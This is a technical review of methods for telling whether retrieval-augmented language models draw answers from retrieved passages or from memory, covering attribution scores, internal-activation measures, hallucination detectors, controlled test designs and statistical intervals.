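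Suppose the three-passage example involves a yes-or-no question and the model gives the wrong answer. The probability of that answer is 1 − *v*, so every credit changes sign. D's Shapley value for the wrong answer is +0.167, while A and B each have −0.283, so D contributed to the answer the model gave but reduced the chance of a correct one.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the passages a model's output depends on, from corroborative attribution, which identifies passages that support the output. A contributive method should credit a passage even if the model misread it. This helps trace errors, but it will mislead a reader who takes the credit as a sign of good evidence.

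*MaxShapley* instead uses a language model to score how well each source supports each key point of the answer. The value of a set of sources depends on its best score for each point, so two equally good copies split the credit for a point, and a source that supports nothing gets zero. No source can get negative credit, because adding a source never lowers the best score. This may suit a system for rewarding publishers, but it can't detect when a source distracts the model.

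### Does a disagreement in rank prove distraction?

Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, compared the retriever's ranking of ten passages with a ranking by approximate Shapley credit in the model's answer. They defined two kinds of failure:

- **Wasted retrieval:** the retriever's top passage is not among the three that get the most credit.
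- **Noise distraction:** the passage with the most credit is not among the retriever's top three.

They tested two retrievers, DRAGON and Arctic Embed 2, with three models on three datasets. Wasted retrieval ranged from 16.0% to 77.5% of questions and noise distraction from 15.0% to 83.0%. The table includes the lowest and highest values of each. PopQA is the set of questions, often about obscure subjects, that Mallen and colleagues gave to GPT-3, and QAMPARI has questions with several answers.

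| Dataset | Retriever | Model | Wasted retrieval | Noise distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | DRAGON | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.5% | 76.0% |
| PopQA | Arctic Embed 2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 83.0% |
| PopQA | Arctic Embed 2 | Gemma 3 12B | 41.5% | 31.5% |
| QAMPARI | DRAGON | Qwen2.5 7B | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| QAMPARI | DRAGON | Gemma 3 12B | 41.0% | 38.0% |

Two unrelated rankings of ten passages would give a rate of 70% on both measures. At the highest rates, the two rankings therefore had almost nothing in common, or disagreed slightly more than they would by chance.

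This disagreement doesn't prove that the model was distracted, because a distracting passage has to make the answer worse. The model may have used a lower-ranked copy of the same evidence. Copies are likely on PopQA, where the passages came from Wikipedia pages about the subjects. For example, a search for the screenwriter of the film *May* returned several pieces of the same article. The retriever can also rank passages wrongly, so a model that relies on the sixth passage may be using the context correctly. On PopQA, though, the top passage was relevant for 82% to 84.5% of questions, so errors at the top of the list can't explain most of the disagreement.

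Answers from memory also add to the count of noise distraction. When asked who wrote "And did those feet in ancient time", Qwen received passages about Egyptian pharaohs and other unrelated subjects. It replied that the documents didn't contain the answer and correctly named William Blake. Ranking the passages by credit puts one of them first even when none supplied the answer. If that ranking is arbitrary, the question has a 70% chance of counting as noise distraction.

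Randl and colleagues found that the retriever and the model tended to agree more closely when answers were correct. But clear, easily found evidence can produce both agreement and correct answers, so the association doesn't show that disagreement caused the errors. A better test would remove the most-credited passage and check whether wrong answers become right. This would measure whether the passage harmed the answer, whereas Amiraz and colleagues' distracting effect counts any failure to refuse.

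### What citations add

In Khan and Bhuyan's test, the citations that followed four copied words look unfaithful because the model had already made the same claims without those words. But this is leave-one-out reasoning and shares that method's weakness, because the altered passage did contain the words in the second run and the model may have drawn on them. Khan and Bhuyan concede that citing the passage could count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages.

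The researchers inserted a passage from a different question. When the passage lacked the copied words, the models cited it for 17 of 7,625 claims. When the researchers added the words, Qwen2.5-7B cited it for 2% to 11% of claims, depending on the dataset.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) provides stronger evidence that citing and answering can vary independently. By intervening inside Llama 3.1 8B, van Dort and Heuss found that whether the model cited a document depended heavily on whether the document mentioned the entity in the question, such as Uganda in a question about that country's capital. In cases where the model had failed to cite a relevant document, they then amplified the components involved in citing by 20%. This restored more than 90% of the missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were correct, although these were simple questions with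 one document each.

Training for correct answers doesn't seem to make citations more reliable either. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Two moved their citations to the copied words about as often as the original model, and the third did so 3.0 percentage points more often on questions based on web pages. The experiment could have missed improvements smaller than about 7 points.

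To find out whether a cited passage contributed to correctness, an evaluator has to remove it, along with any other passage that contains the same evidence, and measure accuracy again. If the model in the three-passage example cites A, removing only A lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.7, while removing both A and its copy lowers it to 0.2.

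## Measures from probabilities and internal activity

When a model's memory and a passage give the same correct answer, accuracy can't show which one the model used. Some researchers instead measure how the context changes the model's output probabilities, or examine the internal activity that produces them. In principle, these methods can detect a passage's influence even when the answer stays the same. But a passage with no evidence can also change the probabilities and internal activity.

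### Shifts in probability

Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted to know how much private text a model reveals from the documents in its prompt. If a document contains John Doe's address and the model outputs it, the document looks like the source. But if the model gives the same address after someone blanks it out in the document, the model must have learned it in training. Flemings and colleagues therefore compare the probability of each output token with and without a part of the context. They call the difference context influence:

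τ = |log *p*(*y*ₜ | *D*, *x*, *y*₍earlier₎) − log *p*(*y*ₜ | *D* without *D*ᵢ, *x*, *y*₍earlier₎)|

Here *D* is the context, *D*ᵢ is the removed part, which can be all of *D*, *x* is the question, and *y*₍earlier₎ is the answer up to token *y*ₜ. The influence on a whole answer is the sum of the influences on its tokens.

The context influence measure was tested on two models of the same size, OPT and GPT-Neo, with abstracts of medical papers as context. GPT-Neo's training data included such abstracts and OPT's did not. GPT-Neo repeated the abstracts slightly more often, but its context influence was lower (38.8 compared with 45.7), as would be expected if it had learned some of the text in training. Part of the gap may have another cause, because one of the paper's tables gives GPT-Neo a lower influence on news articles too (77.9 compared with 85.2), although another table gives both models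 85.2.

*Parameters vs. Context*, the source of the memorization ratios for Llama and Mistral models, uses the whole probability distribution instead of one token. Its measure starts from entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Confidence Gain = *H*(without context) − *H*(with context)

A positive gain means the context made the model more certain. *Parameters vs. Context* treats a negative gain as a sign that the context conflicts with the model's memory, and adjusts the model's output only at tokens where the gain is negative. In its tests on Natural Questions, supporting passages clearly lowered entropy. Conflicting passages tended to raise it, though less clearly in two of the four models. The tests included no irrelevant passages, so they don't show whether a negative gain indicates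 a conflict or just a disturbance from irrelevant text.

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose a model knows which team Colin Kaepernick played for, and its next token can only be the start of "49ers", of a refusal or of one other answer. The table gives the context influence on each row's most likely token, using natural logarithms.

| Context | "49ers" | Refusal | Other | Context influence | Confidence Gain |
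|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Gold passage | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.18 | +0.64 |
| Irrelevant passage 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.61 | −0.44 |
| Irrelevant passage 2 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 2.26 | +0.64 |

The gold passage has the least influence because the model already knew the answer. Both irrelevant passages have far more influence, although they supply no evidence. Passage 1 looks like a conflict when measured by Confidence Gain, although it contradicts nothing. Passage 2 gets the same gain as the gold passage, because a model can be as certain about refusing as about answering.

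A random-passage baseline helps with part of this. If irrelevant passage 1 serves as the baseline, the gold passage's effect on "49ers" splits into two terms:

log(0.96/0.80) = log(0.96/0.40) + log(0.40/0.80)

0.182 = 0.875 − 0.693

The first term on the right compares the gold passage with irrelevant text, and the second is the disturbance from irrelevant text alone. With passage 2 as the baseline, the first term would be 3.87, even though the gold passage's own effect would be unchanged. Comparing the gold passage with a random one therefore also requires the result with no passage.

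*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) uses a random baseline to detect hallucinations, which in this research means statements that the retrieved documents contradict or don't support. It compares the model's next-token probabilities given those documents with its probabilities given documents from another question. The distance measure, maximum mean discrepancy, gives less weight to shifts between tokens with similar meanings. Detection performance hardly changed across five choices of random document, though the scores of individual answers may have varied more.

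This baseline removes much of the effect of length and format, but it doesn't separate evidence from misleading text. A passage that names the wrong team can move the probabilities as far from the baseline as a gold passage does. If the retrieved passages are as useless as the random ones, the model may refuse to answer in both cases. The distance is then close to zero, even though the retrieved passages stopped the model from giving a correct answer that it gives without any passages.

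### The residual stream

Other measures use the model's internal activity. Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token position, and every layer adds to that vector. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, write the result of layer *l* as

**x**⁽ˡ⁾ = **x**⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + **v**₍attention₎⁽ˡ⁾ + **v**₍feed-forward₎⁽ˡ⁾

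This running sum is called the residual stream, after the residual connections that let each layer add to its input rather than replace it. "Residual" has a different meaning in the residual measures, in which unexplained correct answers are attributed to memory. There it refers to what is left after subtraction.

One of the two added vectors comes from attention and the other from the feed-forward network. Attention brings in information from other positions, such as a name in a retrieved passage. The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Earlier research found that feed-forward networks store many facts, so researchers often use attention to measure reliance on the context and feed-forward activity to measure reliance on stored facts.

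That division is only approximate. Attention can also carry a fact that the model recalled at an earlier position, such as the subject's name in the question, and feed-forward networks can help with copying. In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson (2024) studied ATLAS, a model trained together with its retriever. When ATLAS copied an answer from a passage, its feed-forward networks played a larger part than attention in carrying the copied tokens to the output.

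### ReDeEP's two scores

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2025) measure reliance on context from attention and reliance on memory from feed-forward activity. They designed the scores to detect hallucinations when the retrieved passages are accurate and relevant.

They calculate the external context score for each attention head, one of many units in a layer that each draw on earlier tokens in their own way:

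1. For each answer token, software finds the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention.
2. It averages the final-layer vectors of those tokens into one vector, **e**.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between **e** and the answer token's own final-layer vector, **x**. This is **e** · **x** / (‖**e**‖ ‖**x**‖), which is high when the vectors point in similar directions.
4. It averages the result over the answer.

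The parametric knowledge score comes from the feed-forward networks:

1. For each answer token, software takes the residual stream just before and just after a feed-forward network.
2. It converts both vectors into next-token probabilities, as if the model had stopped at that point. Researchers call this conversion the logit lens.
3. It measures how far apart the two distributions are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
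4. It averages the result over the answer.

The hallucination score is a weighted sum of the parametric scores minus a weighted sum of the context scores, over selected layers and heads. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher average context scores on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. The table gives the detection results as AUC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated response above a randomly chosen truthful one. The second version scores segments of text instead of single tokens.

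| Model | Dataset | Token version | Segment version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | RAGTruth | 0.733 | 0.746 |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.688 | 0.795 |
| Llama 2 13B | RAGTruth | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Llama 2 13B | Dolly | 0.723 | 0.842 |

Much of the RAGTruth result seems to come from the mix of tasks. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses when turning structured data into text (data-to-text), compared with 52% when answering questions and 46% when summarising. A rule that flags every data-to-text response, without looking at the model, had an AUC of 0.712. Within single tasks, the token version of ReDeEP had an AUC of 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on data-to-text, where guessing would score 0.5.

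The method's performance also depends on its settings. For Llama 3 8B on Dolly, Dubanowska and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that some responses in its long-context benchmark could only get a default score of 0.5.

A perfect hallucination detector might still not separate evidence from noise. A model that copies Danny DeVito's name from a passage about *Batman Returns* may get a high context score because it did use the passage. A random passage doesn't score zero, since there is always a top 10% of tokens that receive the most attention. Scoring random passages would show how much similarity to expect when the context has no evidence.

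Adding noise can also change the context score mechanically. Suppose the only context is a gold passage of 150 tokens, so the score uses the top 15. With 14 random passages of the same length added, the context has 2,250 tokens and the score uses the top 225. At least 75 must come from the random passages, even if the model uses the gold passage exactly as before. The average in step 2 gives all 225 tokens equal weight.

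The parametric score has a similar problem, because it counts any change that a feed-forward network makes to the predicted token. The change could be a recalled fact, a move towards refusal or a correction to the form of the answer. Dassen and colleagues also object that the logit lens is an unreliable guide to the residual stream. They instead measure the length of the feed-forward vector and call this length parametric force.

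In two Llama models that wrote reports with citations, parametric force was higher for correct citations than for incorrect ones. Sun and colleagues found a different pattern for hallucinations, though they also used a different task and measure. The result in the Llama models suggests that strong feed-forward activity can accompany correct use of the context, so it shouldn't automatically count as reliance on memory instead.

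### Tracing a shortcut to the context

Causal mediation analysis tests an internal state by changing it. In a common version, researchers run the model on an intact prompt and save its internal vectors. They then damage part of the input, for example by adding random noise to the vectors for the question's subject, and put one saved vector back. If *Y* is the probability of the answer and *M* is the saved vector, the indirect effect is

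*Y*(damaged input, with *M* restored) − *Y*(damaged input)

A large effect means that the restored vector carries information the model needs for the answer.

Two 2024 papers from one research group applied this method to Llama and Phi models: *From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues) and *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues). The second paper used more than 1,200 known facts, with context written by GPT-4. Adding context reduced the indirect effect at the subject's last token, where a model normally gathers what it remembers about the subject. Information flowed instead from the answer's tokens in the context to the last position in the prompt. Both papers call this a shortcut and conclude that the models made minimal use of memory.

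The result illustrates how internal measures can help, because the models could also recall the facts from memory. But a small indirect effect doesn't prove that memory was inactive. If the answer remains in the context, damaging the subject may hardly reduce the answer's probability, so restoring the vector can recover little. Leave-one-out scores have the same weakness when two passages contain the same evidence. The experiments also used context that contained the answer, so they don't show what happens when retrieval returns only noise.

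Farahani and Johansson give a few examples of how ATLAS responds to less helpful context. They asked it for the capital of Sweden and put different sentences in the prompt:

| Context (paraphrased) | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Milan was made Sweden's capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan has been famous in Sweden since 1634 | Milan | 0.98 |
| Milan has been famous since 1634 (no country given) | Stockholm | 0.67 |
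| Milan was made Italy's capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |

The second sentence doesn't support "Milan" as the answer, but ATLAS gave it with even more confidence than after the first. In their main experiments, Farahani and Johansson found that the subject and the relation (here, "Sweden" and "capital of") both helped determine whether ATLAS treated a context as relevant. The answer's tokens mattered most once ATLAS was copying from the context. Tracing can therefore show that an answer came from a passage, but a reader still has to check whether the passage supports the answer.

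### How noise moves internal states

*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* compares relevant, distracting and random passages. For each prompt, it takes the final-layer vector at the last token, from which the model computes the first token of its answer. It then measures how far adding a passage to the question moves this vector.

Random passages shifted the vector a lot, often more than distracting or relevant ones did. The larger the shift, the more likely the model was to refuse. In base models, which refused far less often, most of the shift from random passages disappeared. A large shift therefore seems to reflect refusal more than use of information from the passage.

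Relevant passages moved the vector only a little, even for questions that the model had got wrong closed-book, but a small shift can make a large difference to the answer. On hard trivia questions, Gemma 3 27B's instruct version got 65.2% right with a relevant passage, 0.7% with a distracting one and none with a random one, so the relevant passage clearly supplied usable evidence. The paper's accuracy figures therefore cast doubt on its interpretation of the small shift as a sign that relevant passages often fail to influence the model on hard questions.

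Accuracy can also drop when the vectors shift only slightly. With one relevant and three distracting passages, the vectors stayed close to those with the relevant passage alone, but Gemma's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 82.6% on easy trivia questions and from 65.2% to 57.1% on hard ones.

Random passages are easier to detect from the middle layers than distracting ones. In Llama 4, the vectors for random passages had separated from the rest by layer 23. Those for relevant and distracting passages stayed mixed until around layer 35 and still overlapped in the final layer. Measuring distance from a random-passage prompt would not solve this. The vectors for a relevant passage and for the question with no passage lie close together, so both would be far from that baseline.

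### Checking the scores by intervention

Internal measures are most useful when the model already assigns the correct answer a probability near 1 without context. If that probability is 0.99, a gold passage can raise its logarithm by at most about 0.01, even if the model copies the answer from the passage. Context influence would be close to zero, but tracing might still detect the copying.

Sun and colleagues disturbed the attention heads that tend to copy text and amplified the feed-forward networks most associated with hallucination. Each change reduced the probability of truthful responses more than the same change to other heads or networks did. This shows that the selected components affect the output, but not that a high context score means the model used the passage for a particular answer. Yeh and colleagues make a similar objection.

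Yeh and colleagues tested their scores with four predictions, all of which held in all four models. They predicted that context scores would be higher with documents than without, and higher for summaries than for question answering. They also predicted that their memory score, which rises when the final token becomes likely only in later layers, would be higher without documents than with them, and higher for data-to-text writing than for summaries.

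These tests are useful but not very demanding. Two of them assume in advance which tasks rely more on each source. They also compare averages over more than 65,000 tokens, where even a small difference can be statistically significant. A score could pass all four tests and still be wrong for many individual answers.

A stricter test would start with questions for which the model's memory and the passage agree. The evaluator would record each answer's context score, then block the model's attention to the passage or change the answer in it. If the score measures dependence on the passage, answers with high scores should change more often than answers with low scores. Blocking attention can also disrupt the model for other reasons, so the evaluator should add a random passage of the same length and block attention to that in a separate run.

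## Test designs that separate evidence from noise

A control is a prompt that differs from the main one in a single respect, so that a change in the answers points to a single cause. *MemDelta* (2026), a protocol for testing agents that keep notes between sessions, follows this rule by changing one component at a time while keeping the task, and where possible the prompts, fixed. It then checks whether the conclusion still holds. In tests on three families of models, conclusions about retrieval changed once the researchers controlled individual components. Applying the same rule to a retrieval test gives about seven kinds of prompt, or arms.

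### Building the arms

The evaluator runs the closed-book arm first, with the same instruction as every other arm. This avoids the error in Fasolino's comparison, where only one of the prompts allowed the model to use its memory. The evaluator then adds neutral filler text as long as the passages to remove the effect of length. Even blank space and meaningless strings have changed scores, so it's worth trying two kinds of filler.

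Random passages then replace the filler. The change in accuracy shows the effect of real but irrelevant text, including any refusals it causes. When distracting passages replace the random ones, the further change shows how much harm their resemblance to the question does. Without the random condition, an evaluator would attribute to resemblance accuracy losses that any passage would have caused.

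The next arm contains the gold passage and filler. It shows how well the model reads when nothing misleads it, so a failure to find the evidence can't be mistaken for a failure to use it. Replacing the filler with distracting passages shows how much noise harms performance when the evidence is present. The gold passage has to stay in the same position in both arms, because position also affects answers. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) includes a control for position in its tests of medical questions. Two of its five conditions contain the same correct document and the same contradictory one in opposite orders, so any difference in results between these conditions must come from the order.

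Adding noise can easily remove evidence too. Muthyam replaced each retrieved passage with a random one, with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%, and scores fell as the probability rose. This keeps the number of passages fixed, but a gold passage is as likely to be replaced as any other, so the fall in scores combines the effects of lost evidence and added noise. Replacing only the passages that aren't gold would have measured the effect of noise alone.

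None of these arms can be used to distinguish memory from reading when both give the same answer. In the last arm, the evaluator therefore edits the answer in the gold passage, for example so that Colin Kaepernick plays for another team, and counts how often the model names that team. Accuracy is a poor score here because a refusal and the planted team both count as wrong. *RAG-Stress* (2026) counts only the cases in which a model that was right before the edit switches to the planted answer. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, proposes a similar test with a mixed arm, which shows whether a correct passage keeps the model from following a false one. Both tests use only questions that the model got right beforehand, so they need a repeated baseline run.

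The unedited gold passage has to stay in the test as a comparison, because a model can misread a passage and only its results on the unedited version show how often it does. *FIDES* (2026), which tests a method for making models follow retrieved text, argues that any fall in accuracy on edited passages shows a failure to follow the evidence rather than a failure to find it. Giving the model a fixed passage does rule out retrieval errors, but some of the fall could still come from misreading.

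Another option is to remove memory from the test. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) keeps the reasoning structure of existing questions but replaces every name with an invented one. A model should then score close to zero closed-book, and nearly all its correct answers should come from the passages. This works well for comparing retrievers, but it can't show what a model does with passages about facts it already knows.

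### Evidence and noise as two switches

Four of these arms form a two-by-two design, in which the evaluator switches evidence and noise on and off separately. All four prompts have the same instruction and length, with filler in place of whatever is missing. Suppose a model gets these accuracies:

| | Filler | Distracting passages | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gold passage | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
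| Gold passage | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Effect of evidence | +0.50 | +0.40 | |

The evidence adds 50 points without noise and 40 with it. The noise costs 10 points without evidence and 20 with it. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of evidence:

interaction = (0.70 − 0.30) − (0.90 − 0.40) = −0.10

The noise lowers the model's score by 0.10 whether or not the evidence is present, and it reduces the gain from the evidence by another 0.10. An ordinary comparison between the prompt with everything and the prompt with only filler therefore gives a gain of 0.30, which is 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.10.

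The sign of the interaction depends on the scale. In percentage points, evidence helps less when there is noise. As a ratio, it helps slightly more, multiplying accuracy by 2.25 without noise (0.90/0.40) and by 2.33 with it (0.70/0.30). Both scales are valid, so anyone who claims that noise makes a model worse at using evidence should state which one they used.

The four numbers also help with practical decisions. Suppose the retriever finds the gold passage for 60% of questions and always returns distracting passages as well. If hits and misses are equally hard, accuracy is

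0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.54

Raising the hit rate to 80% would bring this to 0.62. Filtering out all the distracting passages while keeping the hit rate at 60% would bring it to 0.70. For this system, a better filter would help twice as much as the better retriever, but the 14-point accuracy gain does not show this difference.

### Pairs, repeats and intervals

Every question appears in all the arms, so the evaluator can report the newly correct and newly wrong answers, *G* and *L*. For *N* questions, the standard error of the gain is approximately

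SE = √[*G* + *L* − (*G* − *L*)²/*N*] / *N*

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the gain. In the first trivia test by Dong and colleagues, 14.7% of about 2,000 answers became right and 13.2% became wrong. The standard error is 1.2 points, so the gain of 1.4 points has an interval from about −0.9 to 3.7. The test can't rule out that retrieval had no net effect. Treating the two runs as separate groups of questions would have given a wider interval, of 3.1 points either side instead of 2.3.

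Interactions are harder to measure because they combine the errors of four accuracies. With 500 questions and the figures in the table above, the margin of error would be about 5 points for the effect of evidence without noise and nearly 8 for the interaction, assuming each question's results are independent across arms. Results for the same question are usually positively correlated, which narrows both margins, but 100 questions would still rarely be enough to detect an interaction of 10 points.

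Small groups of questions need a different formula for the confidence interval. If a model keeps all 40 of its correct answers after the evaluator adds noise, the usual formula gives a loss of 0% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval gives 0% to 8.8%. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues) used the Wilson interval for its charts and left out any group with fewer than 40 questions.

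Running each question several times gives a rate instead of a single right-or-wrong result. A question that the model gets right in three of eight closed-book runs enters the comparison as 0.375. The evaluator should also draw new random passages for each run, because some will reduce accuracy more than others. Eight runs of 500 questions provide less information than one run of 4,000 different questions, so the calculation has to treat all the runs of a question as one unit. A bootstrap does this by resampling whole questions with replacement thousands of times and recording how much the result varies.

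### Labelling contexts by sufficiency

The design above requires identifying which prompts contain evidence. Gold labels are often wrong about this because they can miss passages that contain the answer and mark passages that have lost it. Muthyam counted a hit when any retrieved piece came from the paragraph the question was written about. With five pieces per question, 83.4% of questions were hits on average, but only 79.6% of the prompts contained the answer. Before retrieval, cutting the text into small pieces and discarding the shortest had removed the answer to as many as 23 of the 500 questions.

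*Sufficient Context* (2024) uses an automatic rater, instead of the annotations, to judge whether the supplied text contains enough information to answer each question. The researchers then examined the answers with sufficient and insufficient context separately. Models frequently gave wrong answers even with sufficient context, so having the evidence didn't guarantee that they used it. To the researchers' surprise, models also gave many correct answers with insufficient context.

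The relabelling removes one error from residual measures such as the unsupported correctness rate, because unmarked evidence no longer counts as a miss. The remaining correct answers still don't measure memory, since some may come from guesses or partial clues. The yes-or-no label also groups contexts that give half the answer with contexts that give nothing, and the paper suggests a graded score as future work.

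Rater errors matter most in the group labeled insufficient. Suppose 700 of 1,000 contexts are sufficient, the model is right on 85% of those and 20% of the others, and the rater mislabels a random 10% of each group. The rater then labels 340 contexts insufficient, including 70 that are sufficient. The model is right on about 60 of those 70 and on 54 of the other 270, so its accuracy on contexts labeled insufficient is 33% instead of 20%. More than half of those correct answers had the evidence in the prompt. A rater that is right 90% of the time can therefore still mislead an evaluator who wants to measure memory.

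The label also depends on what the rater gets to read. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026), the rater is a language model that sees the question, the correct answer and an excerpt of the context. Software builds the excerpt in these steps:

1. It searches the context for each part of the correct answer, ignoring parts shorter than three characters.
2. It takes the first exact match and up to 900 characters on either side.
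3. It joins these pieces and cuts the result at 9,000 characters.
4. If nothing matches, it uses the first 9,000 characters of the context.

Suppose the question is about the capital of Germany, and the context praises Berlin's nightlife on the first page and calls Berlin the capital on the fifth. The excerpt would contain only the nightlife passage, so the rater should label it insufficient, even though the model had the evidence. The paper acknowledges that the label describes the excerpt. The rater could also label an insufficient excerpt sufficient. Its instructions forbid it to use its own knowledge, but it has seen the correct answer and may know the fact, so it could overlook a missing step.

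The best check is to have people label a sample of the contexts, including some that the rater called insufficient even though the model answered correctly, because a labeling error in those cases would make it look as if the model had answered from memory.

### Memory from the wrong scene

Random and distracting passages are wrong-source controls, since they give the model the same kind of material from the wrong place. One of the clearest demonstrations of such a control comes from video models. Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, studied models that store representations of earlier frames and retrieve them later, for instance when the camera returns to a place. Researchers usually test these models with and without the stored frames. Tiwari and colleagues left the retrieval process running and swapped only the content it delivered. If *S*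 is the model's score, then

recovery = [*S*(substitute) − *S*(none)] / [*S*(correct) − *S*(none)]

A recovery of 100% means that the substitute helps as much as the correct content, and 0% means that it doesn't help at all.

Their main tests used DINO-WM, which predicts an internal vector representing how a scene will look. On Ego-Exo4D, a collection of videos of human activities, its prediction error on returning to a place was 0.851 without stored frames and 0.456 with the correct ones. The table gives the recovery for each substitute over 933 such returns.

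| Substitute | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Average of the stored content from training | 100% |
| Stored content from another scene | 93% |
| One fixed vector, trained for this purpose | 40% |
| Random vector | 1% |
| Zeros | 0% |

In a separate check on 100 returns, content from the wrong scene gave 99% of the benefit of the stored frames. The frames helped the model, but almost none of that help depended on whether they showed the right scene. A comparison of results with and without the stored frames would have looked like strong evidence of recall.

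Tiwari and colleagues suggest that any realistic content repairs the model's internal representation. They tested this by gradually moving the average vector away from the vectors seen in training. Recovery fell from 102% to 1%, although the vector never held information about the scene. In a rough parallel in text, random passages raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy by making broken outputs rarer. The difference between right and wrong scenes was about equally small for distinctive activities, such as making sushi, and for generic ones, such as basketball, which counts against the alternative explanation that the scenes all look alike.

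Other video models gave different results. In WorldMem, which generates Minecraft scenes, content from a different place on the same journey recovered 94.1% of the benefit, while content from another journey through a different landscape recovered 43.7%. SAM 2, which tracks objects through a video, needed the correct content. It scored 0.926 with the correct spatial memory, 0.182 with another object's and 0.173 with zeros, so the wrong memory recovered about 1% of the benefit. This test covered only ten videos, but the result was similar in 100 cases where an object disappeared and came back.

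The difference makes sense, because predicting a plausible room may not require the details of that particular room, while tracking an object requires knowing which object it is. Most factual questions resemble the tracking task, since a passage about the wrong quarterback seldom names the right team. In the two-by-two example, recovery with distracting passages is (0.30 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40), or −20%. An evaluator who has run only the closed-book and gold arms doesn't know this figure.

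### Randomising what the model sees

The designs described so far need a gold passage for each question. An agent that has collected hundreds of notes about a user has no such labels, so its developers may try to learn from its record which notes are useful. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) shows why this can fail. A retriever gives the same result each time for the same question and notes. If it never retrieves a certain note, deleting that note changes nothing, so the note's measured value is zero whether it is useless or contains exactly what the model needed.

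They write the value of a note *m* for a question *q* as

*U*(*m* | *q*) = *P*(retrieved | *q*) × *U*ᵣ(*m* | *q*)

*U*ᵣ is the change in the expected score when the note is in the prompt. If the probability of retrieval is zero, *U*ᵣ can't be estimated from the ordinary system's data, however much there is. This problem was common on LongMemEval, a test of long conversation histories, where the retriever never returned 54% of the notes that the questions required, and on a similar test called LoCoMo, where it never returned 67%.

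One design randomises part of the prompt. The model reads six notes, some of which the software draws at random from a pool of about 32 to 36. It spreads the draws evenly, so with 90 prompts, two random notes per prompt and a pool of 32, each note in the pool appears five or six times. The estimate of *U*ᵣ is the average score when the note was shown minus the average score when it wasn't. Because the draws are random, whether a note appears doesn't depend on how easy or popular the question is.

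Behnam and Wang compared random display with randomly deleting notes from the store. More than half of the deletions left the retrieved notes unchanged. They measured success as the chance that a required note got a higher estimate than one that wasn't required. That chance was 0.542 with random deletion, barely better than guessing, and 0.664 with random display. The two methods did equally well for notes that the retriever already returned at least 80% of the time, so the improvement came from showing the model notes the retriever would otherwise have left out.

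A success rate of 0.664 is still modest. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, five or six appearances per note leave a standard error of around 0.2 in each estimate. Many questions also needed several notes at once. The share of correct answers stayed near 0.2 until the prompt held every required note, then rose to 0.73, so showing only one of them may reveal little. Most notes also matter for very few questions. On LoCoMo, estimates for individual questions reached 0.784, compared with 0.581 for estimates averaged over questions.

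Behnam and Wang also used labels to make sure that the pool contained the notes relevant to the test questions. They tried three ways of choosing a pool without labels, and all of them missed nearly every relevant note.

### Removal, contradiction and a two-part criterion

Once an evaluator has the passage behind a particular answer, there are two direct ways to test its role. As Tang and colleagues describe it, *CounterMem*, a 2026 paper by Baklanov, Barkan and Koenigstein, keeps the system the same and either removes the retrieved evidence or replaces it with contradictory evidence, to see whether the answer changes. The two tests tell an evaluator more together than separately:

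| Evidence removed | Evidence contradicted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer or refusal | Follows the new evidence | The answer came from the passage |
| Same answer | Follows the new evidence | Memory and the passage could each supply it |
| Same answer | Same answer | Memory, or a copy of the evidence elsewhere in the prompt |
| Refusal | Same answer | Memory, held back by an instruction not to answer without evidence |

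Removing the context alone wouldn't distinguish the second row from the third, and contradicting it alone wouldn't distinguish the first from the second. As the last row shows, a refusal after removal doesn't prove that the model lacked the fact.

Tang and colleagues propose a criterion for attributing a correct answer to retrieval. An evaluator must show that the model couldn't answer correctly without the evidence, and that the evidence changed its answer. This is stricter than most measures in use. Neither a correct answer with the gold passage nor a correct citation is enough to meet it.

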